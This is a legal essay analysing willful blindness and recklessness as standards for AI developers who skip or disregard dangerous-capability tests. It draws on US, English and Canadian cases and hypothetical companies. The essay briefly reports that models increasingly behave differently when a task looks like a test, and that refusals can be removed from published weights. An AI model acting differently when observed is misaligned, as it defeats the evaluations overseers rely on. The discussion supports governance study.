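# Willful Blindness and Recklessness as Legal Standards for Releasing AI Models with Dangerous Capabilities

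## Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the levels of fault in law

Willful blindness and recklessness are two of the levels of fault that courts recognize. A person is willfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Judges developed both standards largely in cases about individuals, such as a courier who never opens the suitcase or a driver who speeds through a town. The standards are now relevant to frontier developers, the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models, because these companies largely decide for themselves how hard to look for dangerous capabilities in their models and what to do about any they find.

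A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could enable serious harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Few people outside the company developing a model can look for these capabilities before release, and society relies heavily on developers to find them. If a company declines to look, there may be nobody else who does. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) calls the present regulation of AI development "anemic" and expects tort law, the civil law under which injured people sue for compensation, to govern most of the field until legislatures do more.

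### How a model reaches the public

A frontier model consists of a vast set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts over weeks or months using billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Developers then refine the model for use in a stage called post-training. They alternate between further training and tests until the model meets their specifications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred independent experts. Developers do not write the model's abilities in by hand, and nobody can yet reliably identify them from the weights, so developers learn what the model can do mainly by trying it. The first signs of a dangerous capability can therefore appear during training, well before any formal test, and a developer that does not check unfinished versions will miss them.

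Before releasing a model, developers usually run evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can or will do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes three methods of evaluating weapons and hacking risks. Automated tests give the model large sets of tasks. They are easy to repeat but capture little of the back-and-forth a real attacker would use. In red-teaming, staff or outsiders look for weaknesses by trying to make the model behave dangerously. A human uplift trial measures how much further people get on a task with the model's help than without it. The result depends on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they receive.

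Those design choices give a developer many ways to test less thoroughly without canceling any tests. It can run only the cheap automated tests, keep outside experts away, or give the red team two days when two weeks would be usual. It can also test only the version of the model that refuses dangerous requests, even though developers commonly keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testing only the version that refuses shows how well the refusals work, but much less about what the model could do for someone who got around them.

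Even a thorough evaluation leaves doubt about a model's risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, since testers with limited access or resources often miss flaws, and models increasingly behave differently when a task looks like a test. A little extra training or software can also raise a model's performance sharply, and Ramakrishnan points out that the best ways of drawing out a capability may emerge only after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the behavior in use of AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, as difficult to predict from pre-release testing alone. Developers therefore almost always have incomplete evidence when they decide whether to release a model, and questions of fault will mostly concern what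 they concluded from that evidence, or should have concluded.

Many companies now publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance which capability levels trigger which safeguards. For instance, a company might commit to adding monitoring and tighter security if its model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The commitments remain largely voluntary, though a few laws have begun to require parts of them. In practice, the people who receive an alarming test result also decide whether it is serious enough to act on, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

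A developer can disregard a dangerous test result. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that companies may cut corners on testing, skip outside red-teaming and rationalize away warning signs, and that competition might push them to release systems despite finding safety risks. It compares this to the case of OxyContin, whose makers kept marketing the drug aggressively after learning that it was addictive. The comparison does more to explain why a company might disregard a risk than to show that AI companies do so. Releasing a model after a worrying result is also not disregard in itself. In 2025, for example, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make weapons, and they released those models with additional safeguards.

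OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes three layers of safeguards: training that makes the model refuse, separate programs called classifiers that screen for abuse while the system runs, and later review of usage to detect and disrupt bad actors. How much these layers protect depends on how the model is released. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for suspicious use, correct the model and cut off a customer, but one that publishes the weights for download gives up all of these abilities. Anyone can then copy the model, a moderately skilled user can remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall it or see what people do with it. Open release has real benefits, such as letting independent researchers study the model closely, but a developer that chooses it also chooses to have far less chance of learning about misuse afterwards.

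Developers can stage or restrict access too. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. It judged in its *System Card* (2026), the published report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic gave the public Claude Fable 5.1, which has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and limited direct access to the more permissive Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organizations. The company ran most of the tests itself and used outside evaluators for some.

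After release, the developer can keep learning about the model from usage data, user complaints and researchers who report flaws. This requires staff and a procedure for handling the information. A company can avoid looking at this stage by never setting up such a procedure, without ever making an explicit decision not to look.

### The levels of fault

Mens rea is the mental state that a crime requires. In the United States, the most influential scheme for grading it is the *Model Penal Code*, published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners. The Code is a draft for legislatures and binds nobody until a state enacts it. Its drafters wanted to replace older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, according to H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, part of an open legal casebook. *Stated Culpability Requirements*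 (England, 2022) counted twenty-five states whose provisions on mental states show the Code's influence. Federal criminal statutes use their own terms, most often "knowingly" and "willfully".

The Code has four levels, and strict liability lies below them.

| Level | State of mind | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting to do the act or bring about the result | A driver steers at a neighbor because he wants to hurt him. |
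| Knowledge | Awareness that a fact exists or that a result is practically certain | A driver late for a flight forces his car through a packed crowd, wishing nobody harm but sure that he will hit someone. |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A driver whose brakes have failed twice that morning takes the car down a steep hill past a school. |
| Negligence | Failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not one noticed the risk | A driver tows a heavy trailer onto the highway, and it never occurs to him to check the hitch. |
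| Strict liability | None required | A driver gets a speeding ticket although his speedometer, unknown to him, reads low. |

Recklessness and negligence are closer in law than in everyday speech. Under the Code, both require a substantial and unjustifiable risk and a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved. They differ in whether the person is aware of the risk. A driver who notices the danger and carries on is reckless, while one who should have noticed it but didn't is negligent.

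Knowledge and recklessness differ in how certain a person is, and the Model Penal Code defines knowledge separately for facts and results. A person knows a fact if they are aware that it exists, and knows a result if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. A developer with strong evidence from testing may know that its model can help with weapons, which is a fact, while being far from practically certain that anyone will die, which is a result. Whether that developer has "knowledge" depends on whether the offense concerns the fact or the result. Courts use the doctrine of willful blindness, which is not a fifth level of fault, to treat some people who avoided confirming a fact as though they had known it.

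The Code also sets three rules for applying these levels. Proof of a higher level satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a prosecutor who must prove recklessness can do so by proving knowledge. If a statute names one level without saying which parts of the offense it governs, that level applies to all the material parts unless the statute plainly shows a contrary purpose. If a statute names no level, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness, so negligence is enough for a crime only where the legislature has said so.

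Strict liability has a small place in criminal law. The Code reserves it for minor offenses called violations and for statutes outside the Code whose text plainly shows that the legislature intended it. New Hampshire's enacted version, the General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, similarly requires one of the four mental states for murder, felonies and misdemeanors, but may require none for a violation.

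### Criminal law and tort law

The term "negligence" is used in both criminal law and tort law, which have different purposes. Criminal law punishes conduct that society regards as morally blameworthy. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that because the punishment can be severe, legislatures mostly reserve it for people who acted deliberately rather than inadvertently. Tort law serves mainly to compensate people for injuries. It also deters, since a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them.

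In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A convicted company faces fines, and a convicted executive may go to prison. In a tort case, the injured person sues and usually only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. American lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and English and Canadian lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. The usual remedy is money to compensate for the loss. For especially bad conduct, a court may add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

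Tort negligence is also easier to commit. Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and any failure to take that care, even one that isn't gross, breaches the duty. If a driver glances down at a map for a second and hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg, a civil jury could readily find negligence and make the driver pay for the injury. A prosecutor would struggle to convict the driver under the Code's definitions, because a second's inattention is hardly a gross deviation from how reasonable people drive, many offenses require that the driver noticed the risk, and the evidence would have to exclude reasonable doubt. Any one of these differences can make the same conduct negligent in tort but not criminal.

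A tort claim for negligence requires an injury that the carelessness caused, but some crimes, such as recklessly endangering another person, require no injury.

Tort negligence is the legal standard that most clearly applies to AI developers. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) think it plausible that a company would be liable under existing law if it released a powerful system without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse or adding reasonably effective safeguards, and a criminal then used the system to build a computer worm that did millions of dollars of damage. They are cautious about the outcome because states differ over when a business is liable for crimes that other people commit with its product. A jury in such a case would weigh what a careful developer would have done, and courts treat departure from an industry's safety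 practices as strong evidence of carelessness. What the company actually noticed matters much less than it would in a prosecution.

Tort law has strict liability too, for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. Courts rarely add to it. Some product claims also require no proof of fault, but most states have not settled whether software counts as a product.

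### Four invented companies

Four hypothetical companies illustrate these distinctions. Each trains a frontier model that can in fact give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and each releases its model to the public through its own servers. None of them wants anyone to be harmed. Where a legal rule requires an injury, assume that a user has used the model's help to make people seriously ill.

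During post-training, Company A's scientists notice that the model is better than they expected at solving problems in laboratory work on dangerous pathogens, and a short automated test suggests the same. The company has already scheduled a full evaluation with outside experts, but managers who have read the scientists' notes cancel it and release the model on the planned date. The facts so far do not establish whether they did so to save money, to protect the launch, or to avoid learning the result.

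Company B runs the full evaluation. Novices using the model get much further than novices using an internet search, far enough to cross the threshold at which the company's own safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. The executives read and discuss the result, then release the model without adding those safeguards.

Company C tests its model before release and finds nothing alarming. It publishes an address for reporting misuse, and users and outside researchers send reports. The company has assigned nobody to read them and has no other process for learning how people misuse the model.

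Nobody at Company D thinks of biological weapons while planning, training or releasing the model, so the company has no evaluation to cancel and no warning to disregard. Other frontier developers already routinely publish the results of tests for biological weapons capabilities.

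## Willful blindness: when avoiding a test counts as knowledge

Many criminal statutes apply only to people who act "knowingly", and this requirement alone would reward people for not looking. A dealer could buy stolen watches for years without knowingly receiving stolen goods if he never asked where they came from. English judges began to reject this excuse around 1860, and American judges followed. In 1882 a federal trial judge in New Jersey told a jury that it was a "great misapprehension" to think people could shut their eyes to every source of information and then plead ignorance. The US Supreme Court recounted this history in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the leading modern decision on willful blindness.

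Willful blindness is also called deliberate ignorance or conscious avoidance. *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* (Simons, 2022) lists federal cases that applied it to firearms smuggling, health care fraud, money laundering, foreign bribery and environmental crimes. Judges disagree about how strongly a person must suspect a fact, what they must do to avoid confirming it, and whether their reason for avoiding it matters. How a court resolves any of these disagreements could decide a case about a developer that skipped an evaluation.

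### *Jewell* and the Model Penal Code

A man in a Tijuana bar offered Charles Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. Jewell's friend declined to take part because "it didn't sound right". Jewell accepted, although he thought the car probably had something illegal in it. He looked in the glove compartment, under the front seat and in the trunk, found nothing, and concluded that the border officers would find nothing either. He also noticed a secret compartment in the trunk but did not try to open it. It contained 110 pounds of marijuana. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, retold these facts in *United States v. Heredia* (2007).

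Jewell was guilty only if he "knowingly" imported or possessed the marijuana. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him even if he was not actually aware of the drug, if his ignorance came entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The jury convicted, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict. In the majority opinion in *United States v. Jewell*, Browning (1976) reasoned that a person who deliberately stays ignorant is as culpable as one who knows, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things of which they are less than certain. Browning added that if only positive knowledge counted, drug traffickers would exploit this, because many couriers could truthfully testify that they had never seen what they carried.

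These justifications are hard to reconcile. The argument from ordinary meaning implies that willful blindness is a kind of knowledge, while the moral argument implies that it is a different state of mind that deserves the same punishment. The moral argument is therefore open to the objection that judges are punishing something the legislature never mentioned.

For the argument about meaning, Browning relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code. Under that section, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. The section covers existing facts, not future results. As Simons points out, it also does not require avoidance, so someone who is aware of the high probability has knowledge under the Code even if they never had a chance to check. Because of the exception for actual belief, a manager who honestly believes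 that a model is harmless does not know that it is dangerous, however careless that belief may be.

In *United States v. Charles Demore Jewell*, Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, dissented with three colleagues. He preferred the Code's approach and thought the jury instruction departed from it in three ways. First, it never mentioned a high probability that the car held drugs. Without that requirement, he wrote, a child who carries home a gift-wrapped package from Mexico and decides not to peek would have the same "conscious purpose" as a smuggler. Second, it did not tell jurors to acquit Jewell if he actually believed the car held no drugs. Third, it allowed them to convict a man they found truly ignorant. Kennedy accepted that a properly instructed jury could have convicted Jewell on the same evidence, but he objected to judges replacing knowledge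 with another state of mind just because they found the two equally blameworthy.

### A copied deep fryer

*Global-Tech* was a civil case about a deep fryer. The French company SEB had invented a fryer whose outer surfaces stay cool, and it obtained a US patent in 1991. Six years later the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The fryer had no US patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it had the right to sell the design, but did not tell him about the copying. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying that Pentalpha's fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha began selling the fryers to Sunbeam, which undercut SEB's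 price.

SEB later sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. The Supreme Court held that inducement requires knowing that the induced acts infringe a patent. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told Pentalpha about SEB's suit against Sunbeam. The appeals court had still found for SEB, reasoning that Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that a patent existed. By eight votes to one, the Supreme Court rejected that test as too lenient to the plaintiff but upheld the judgment because the evidence was enough to show willful blindness.

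Under Justice Samuel Alito's opinion in *Global-Tech*, a willfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Recklessness requires neither. A reckless person can disregard a risk that is well short of highly probable, as in Simons's example of a courier who thinks there is a twenty percent chance that a package contains drugs. A reckless person also need not avoid any information. A driver who takes a car with failing brakes down a steep hill past a school is reckless even if there is nothing more for him to find out. To be willfully blind, he would have to believe that the brakes had very probably failed and do something like drive out of the garage before the mechanic had finished the inspection.

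The Court inferred Pentalpha's belief from its behavior. The company had researched the market, knew that SEB's fryer was selling well, and thought the technology valuable enough to copy. Its president held many US patents and knew that goods made for overseas markets usually lack US patent markings. The strongest evidence of avoidance was that he did not tell the lawyer about the copying. The Court could think of no motive for this except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability".

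Pentalpha had paid for an inquiry and withheld the fact that would have made it useful. An AI developer could do something similar by hiring outside evaluators, giving them two days with a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests, and later citing their reassuring report. The inference of bad motive would be weaker, though, because a developer might restrict access to a version without safeguards for fear of theft or misuse, while Pentalpha had no innocent reason to withhold the fact from its lawyer. Evidence that staff had warned that the restricted test would miss the capability, and that managers chose it for that reason, would bring the case much closer to *Global-Tech*.

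### England and Canada

The English version is narrow. The criminal law scholar Glanville Williams, whose formulation American judges often quote, would find willful blindness only where "it can almost be said that the defendant actually knew". In his account, the defendant suspects the fact, realizes it is probable, and avoids final confirmation so that he can later deny knowledge. Williams thought any wider definition would make the doctrine indistinguishable from negligence.

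Canadian courts speak of suspicion instead of high probability. In *Sansregret v. The Queen* (1985), which Alexi's *Recklessness and Wilful Blindness* summarizes, a unanimous Supreme Court of Canada said a person is willfully blind when he becomes aware of the need for some inquiry but declines to make it because he does not wish to know the truth. The Court blamed a reckless person for seeing a risk and going ahead, and a willfully blind person for failing to inquire when he knows there is reason to.

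In *R. v. Briscoe* (2010), the Supreme Court of Canada limited willful blindness to "deliberate ignorance", as distinct from a failure to inquire, which may be evidence of recklessness or criminal negligence. According to a passage from the case quoted in *Sentencing* (2017), a legal blog post, the person must be suspicious enough to see the need for further inquiries and deliberately choose not to make them. Briscoe was one of five people charged over the kidnapping, rape and murder of a thirteen-year-old girl. According to York University's *Prosecutorial Pragmatism in R. v. Briscoe* (2010), he said he had not known what the killer intended, so the fact in dispute was another person's plan.

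| Version | What the person must believe | What they must do | Whether the reason matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code § 2.02(7) | The fact is highly probable, with no actual belief to the contrary | Nothing further | No |
| *Global-Tech* | The fact is highly probable | Take deliberate actions to avoid learning it | Not a separate requirement, but good evidence |
| Glanville Williams (England) | The fact is probable, to the point of almost knowing it | Hold back from final confirmation | Yes: to be able to deny knowledge |
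| *Sansregret* and *Briscoe* (Canada) | Suspicion strong enough to show the need for inquiry | Deliberately choose not to inquire | Yes: not wishing to know the truth |

### Whether declining to test is a deliberate action

It is unclear whether avoiding a test result by never commissioning the test meets *Global-Tech*'s requirement of "deliberate actions". The Court criticized the lower court's standard partly because it did not demand active efforts to avoid knowledge, which suggests that merely failing to ask a question is not enough. But the Court also cited, as agreeing with its two requirements, a decision from another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, which counts ignorance as deliberate if a person has notice that crime is particularly likely and "intentionally failed to investigate". The most natural way to reconcile these is that failing to investigate can count, but only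 if the person considered investigating and decided against it.

The Ninth Circuit's *Heredia* decision supports this reading. Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt's car in Arizona when border agents found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk. She admitted she had come to suspect drugs, but said that by then she had passed the last exit before the checkpoint and could not safely stop. Kozinski, writing for the majority, defined a deliberate action as intentional and fully considered, so people who fail to investigate because of coercion, an emergency or the lack of any meaningful choice have not deliberately avoided the truth. The jury was free to disbelieve Heredia's account, and the court upheld her conviction.

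Heredia also argued that prosecutors should have to prove that her motive for staying ignorant was to give herself a defense, but the majority disagreed. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, who supported the result but not the reasoning, warned that the majority's rule could make felons of ordinary businesses such as FedEx. He argued that FedEx must realize some of its packages contain drugs, but chooses not to open them because doing so would take time and money and offend customers. His objection is weaker than it seems, because FedEx has no reason to think any one package is highly likely to contain drugs. But his example describes the typical corporate case, in which managers skip an inquiry because it is slow and expensive and give little thought to a future trial.

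The majority's rule still stands in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, where several frontier developers are headquartered. Under the circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, jurors may find that a defendant knew a fact if the defendant was aware of a high probability that it was true and deliberately avoided learning the truth. Prosecutors need not prove that the defendant avoided the truth in order to have a defense. Jurors must not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed the fact was untrue or was merely negligent, careless or foolish.

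Three environmental prosecutions show how courts apply these ideas inside businesses. Robert Hopkins was the vice president for manufacturing at a Connecticut company that had to send weekly samples of its wastewater to an independent laboratory. Employees tested each sample first. If it contained too much zinc, Hopkins had them discard it and take another. As the deadline approached, they diluted samples with tap water or ran them through a coffee filter. On 25 to 30 occasions, when a subordinate reported that he had produced a passing sample this way, Hopkins replied, "I know nothing, I hear nothing." In *United States v. Hopkins* (1995), Judge Amalya Kearse upheld his conviction and a willful blindness instruction, although there was ample evidence that he had ordered the tampering. Prosecutors may argue that an executive knew and, in the alternative, that he deliberately avoided knowing.

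Charles Yi was chief executive of a company that bought a 204-unit condominium complex. Midpage's *United States v. Charles Yi* (2013) reports that he discussed the likelihood of asbestos while touring the buildings, and that the company had documents indicating that the ceilings contained it. Yi sought bids for removing the asbestos but refused to pay for the work, and workers later scraped the ceilings without adequate protection. The Ninth Circuit approved a willful blindness instruction, using the two-part test that Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Yi* (2013) summarizes. Written warnings in a company's files are strong evidence of what its chief executive believed, at least if he read them.

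The third prosecution, *United States v. Pacific Hide & Fur Depot* (1985), failed on appeal. Hundreds of black metal boxes, some of them leaking, lay around a pit next to a scrapyard in Idaho. They were electrical capacitors containing toxic chemicals called PCBs. The yard's manager knew that transformers, which look quite different, could contain PCBs, but prosecutors had no evidence that he knew what the boxes were. Kennedy, then an appeals judge, reversed the convictions because nothing suggested that the manager had deliberately avoided the truth. The manager had left the boxes in plain view even after learning that federal investigators were interested in the site. Neither a negligent failure to inquire nor reckless disregard was enough. *Heredia* later overruled the part of the decision that required a motive of preparing a defense, but left this point intact.

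### Are the willfully blind as culpable as those who know?

Punishing willful blindness as knowledge is fair only if the two are about equally bad, and scholars have argued for decades over whether they are. Suppose two couriers carry identical packages of drugs. One is almost certain that the package contains drugs, and the other thinks it merely possible. The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch, whose work Simons discusses, holds that the more confident courier is more culpable, other things being equal, and few dispute this. A willfully blind person is less confident than a person who knows, so the two deserve the same punishment only if something else makes the willfully blind person about as culpable.

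Defenders of the doctrine base their case on the person's choice to avoid finding out. Simons describes willful blindness as "recklessness plus", meaning that the person takes an unjustified risk and also has a bad reason for not learning more. Another legal philosopher, Gideon Yaffe, argues that skipping an inquiry can sometimes show as much disregard for other people as knowingly committing the crime. The argument is most persuasive when the person would have gone ahead anyway. If Jewell would have driven the car across the border even after opening the compartment and seeing the marijuana, his ignorance only improved his position in court and made no difference to what he was willing to do.

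Critics reply that people avoid knowledge for many reasons, some of them respectable. In his *Global-Tech* dissent, Kennedy drew on work by the legal scholars David Luban and Deborah Hellman to compare a defense lawyer who knowingly presents a client's perjury with one who avoids learning whether the client is lying. Kennedy wrote that it is "not obvious" whether the two are equally culpable and, citing Luban's *Contrived Ignorance*, that the answer may depend on why the second lawyer stays ignorant. Sarch gives an example closer to product testing, in which a drug manufacturer suspects that its drug may severely harm a small number of patients but declines to study the question because the delay would deny a much larger number an immediate and substantial benefit. Sarch argues that even if this decision is wrong, it is nearly justified, and the manufacturer is less culpable than one that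 sells the drug knowing that those few patients will suffer.

Some scholars would therefore confine the doctrine to people with a bad motive. Robin Charlow's definition covers a person who has very good information that the fact exists, almost believes it, and avoids confirming it with the conscious purpose of escaping criminal liability. Douglas Husak and Craig Callender require that the person have good reason for suspicion, fail to use "reliable, quick, and ordinary measures" of finding out, and want to remain ignorant to avoid blame or liability. Even then, they think the willfully ignorant are sometimes less culpable than people who know and sometimes more, and they favor a lighter punishment. Sarch would instead ask whether the person breached a duty to inform themselves before acting. This would shift attention from a company's private motives to what it owed the public before release.

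The drug example shows that willfully blind people are not always as culpable as those who know. A developer that declines to spend another year on trials of a medically useful model may resemble Sarch's manufacturer. One that cancels a two-week evaluation to keep a launch date has a much weaker excuse. But asking whether the developer would have released the model anyway can lead to a strange conclusion. Suppose the managers cancel the evaluation because an alarming result would have forced them, under the company's own safety framework, to delay the release. They would not have released the model if they had seen that result, so under this test they are less culpable than people who would have. Yet their willingness to act on such a result deserves little credit, because they avoided it in order to release the model.

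Some judges object to the doctrine even if the two groups are equally culpable, because legislatures decide what is a crime. Judge Susan Graber argued in her *Heredia* dissent that Congress knows how to punish people who have "reasonable cause to believe" something, since it has used those words in neighboring drug statutes. She also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because a sensible jury can infer a courier's knowledge from circumstances. If a husband comes home at one in the morning every Friday, refuses to say where he has been and leaves lipstick-stained shirts in the hamper, his wife's friends will agree that she knows about the affair even if she never asks. Simons accepts the doctrine in principle but would narrow it sharply or suspend it until research shows juries can apply it accurately and consistently.

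### What Companies A, C and D avoided learning

Each of the willful blindness decisions concerns a definite fact: that a trunk held marijuana, that a fryer was patented, or that employees were tampering with samples. With AI models, the relevant fact could be one of several, and a statute or claim would have to specify which.

The most natural candidate is a capability. Whether a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon is a fact about the model at the time of release, and a test can provide good evidence of it, much as a laboratory can test a leaking capacitor for PCBs. The comparison is imperfect because help comes in degrees, and evaluators may disagree about how much counts as "real help", whereas a chemist can measure whether a fluid contains more than 50 parts per million of PCBs. A particular misuse, such as a certain customer using the model to plan an attack, is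 a different kind of fact. A test before release could not reveal it, though company records or user reports might.

The "fact" to which a developer is willfully blind must be more than a risk. If it were only that the model might be dangerous, anyone who noticed the danger and released the model would be willfully blind, and the doctrine would be no different from recklessness. The Supreme Court rejected a "known risk" as insufficient for this reason. The eventual harm is not a suitable fact either. Simons reports that courts have not applied the doctrine to results such as a death, so avoiding an evaluation would not amount to knowing that people would fall ill.

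Company A comes closest to willful blindness. It plainly acted deliberately when it canceled a scheduled evaluation. It is harder to establish what the managers believed after reading the scientists' notes. A model can be skilled at laboratory problems without being able to guide a novice through making a weapon, so the managers could say that they thought the danger possible but unlikely. Just Security notes that the unpredictability of generative AI may shield developers where a crime requires knowledge. That argument is much weaker once a company's own scientists have described the capability. An email in which a manager predicts that the model will fail the evaluation would be far better evidence of belief than the notes.

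The managers' motives would matter in some courts and not others. Managers who canceled the evaluation only to protect the launch date would fall outside the definitions of Williams and Charlow, because they were not trying to keep the ability to deny knowledge. *Heredia*'s rule would still cover them, since a launch date is neither coercion nor an emergency. In Canada, prosecutors would have to show that the managers did not wish to know the truth, and impatience alone might not prove it.

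Suppose instead that Company A had never scheduled a full evaluation. The managers' belief would be the same, but the evidence of avoidance would be weaker. A prosecutor would look for evidence that somebody considered testing and decided against it, such as a rejected budget request or a meeting where a manager told a scientist to drop a proposed evaluation. The Canadian formulation fits this situation more easily because choosing not to inquire is enough. Under *Global-Tech*, a documented refusal to test would probably count as a deliberate action, but silence probably would not.

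Company C is further from knowing any particular fact. Its tests found nothing alarming, so it has no reason to believe that the model has the dangerous capability. It surely realizes that some of its many users misuse the model, much as FedEx realizes that some packages contain drugs. But nobody has read the reports, so nobody at the company believes that any specific misuse is highly probable. The company has also done little that looks like a decision not to read them. The case would change if an employee opened a few messages and told an executive that several described the same user seeking help with a pathogen, and the executive told the employee to stop reading. The executive would then have a definite suspicion, an easy way to check it, and a record of having refused.

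Company D is not willfully blind under any version of the doctrine. Nobody there suspected anything, and people cannot deliberately avoid a fact that never occurred to them. The scrapyard manager in *Pacific Hide* was in the same position. Other developers routinely publish results of biological weapons tests, which suggests that Company D should have known better, but that is an argument for negligence.

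### A formula for how easily a company could have known

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to make some of these judgments numerical. Elija Perrier, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, treats a company's knowledge as its capacity to establish a fact quickly and reliably. Each procedure that the company could use, such as a database search or a test, receives a score between 0 and 1:

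score = [1 / (1 + cost / reference time)] × (1 − error rate)

The cost is usually the time that the procedure takes. The reference time is how long an inquiry of that kind should take, which depends on the context. The first part of the formula equals 1 for an instant answer and falls to one half when the procedure takes exactly the reference time. The second part lowers the score for unreliable procedures. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available procedure, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score exceeds a threshold. Perrier uses a threshold of 0.7 in a small simulation and leaves the choice for real cases to the legal context.

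If the reference time is 30 days, an automated test that takes two days and errs 10% of the time scores (1 / (1 + 2/30)) × 0.9, or about 0.84. A human trial that takes a year and errs 5% of the time scores (1 / (1 + 365/30)) × 0.95, or about 0.07. With a threshold of 0.7, the capability would count as something the company could readily have known if the quick test could detect it, but not if only the trial could. The scores depend heavily on the reference time. If it were a year, the trial would score about 0.48, so a court would have to decide which period was reasonable before it could use the formula.

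Perrier sees willful blindness when a company deliberately chooses not to run a cheap, reliable test. One of the paper's examples closely resembles Company A. A data scientist working on a drug trial notices signs of a serious side effect, and a simple statistical test would settle the matter. Her manager, afraid of losing regulatory approval, tells her to stick to the approved analysis plan. Because the test is cheap, innocent explanations for skipping it are less believable. The score is useful evidence in this respect because it quantifies what Husak and Callender called reliable, quick and ordinary measures.

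A single error rate is a crude summary of an evaluation, however, because a test's positive results can be reliable even when its negative results are not. The larger problem is that the score measures how easily a company could have learned a fact, while willful blindness under *Global-Tech* depends on what the defendant believed. Perrier's description of willful blindness includes awareness of a high probability, but the formula omits it, and the paper uses the same score for constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to someone who should have found out.

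The score and the legal test can therefore give opposite results. If Company D could have run the two-day test, it would score 0.84, but it would still not be willfully blind because nobody there suspected the fact. If Company A had instead canceled the year-long trial, it would score only 0.07, but its managers could still be willfully blind if they were already convinced of what the trial would find and canceled it to avoid the proof.

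## Recklessness: releasing a model despite a known risk

Company A's managers can answer an accusation of willful blindness by saying they thought the danger was possible but unlikely. In saying so, they admit much of what a prosecutor needs to prove recklessness. Recklessness also covers Company B, whose executives read the alarming result and released the model anyway.

### The elements of recklessness

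To establish recklessness under section 2.02(2)(c) of the *Model Penal Code*, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant was aware of a risk, that the risk was both substantial and unjustifiable, and that the defendant's conduct was a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do in the same situation.

Awareness is the easiest element to state. An executive who reads that the model helps novices get much further toward making a pathogen, and understands what this implies, is aware of a risk that somebody will use the model to hurt people, even if the executive doesn't expect that to happen.

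The Code does not specify how probable a harm must be for the risk to be substantial, and the threshold depends partly on the reasons for taking the risk. A surgeon who attempts an operation that kills a third of patients takes a substantial risk, but a justifiable one if the patient would otherwise die. A man who fires a pistol into the air above a crowded street to celebrate a football result takes a much smaller risk, but has almost nothing to justify it. *Recklessness*, a comparison of several countries' laws by Australia's Victorian Law Reform Commission, notes that commentators still debate how the requirements that a risk be substantial and unjustifiable relate to each other. It also reports that American courts consider the context and the possible harm, so even a slight chance of death or serious injury may be enough.

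Because recklessness requires a gross deviation, the jury must decide whether the choice was bad enough to be criminal. Jurors must consider the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the defendant knew about. If a developer's testers tried hard to defeat a model's safeguards and could not, releasing the model would not become reckless just because a hacker found a way around them a month later.

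### Noticing a risk, or missing an obvious one

Criminal courts generally use a subjective test for recklessness, which asks whether the defendant was actually aware of the risk. The leading American discussion is in a civil case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). Dee Farmer, a transgender prisoner, sued federal officials who had moved her to a penitentiary where, she said, another inmate beat and raped her within two weeks. She had to show that the officials were "deliberately indifferent" to her safety, and the Court gave this phrase the same meaning as recklessness in criminal law. Under Justice David Souter's opinion, officials are liable only if they knew facts that pointed to a substantial risk of serious harm and concluded from those facts that the risk existed.

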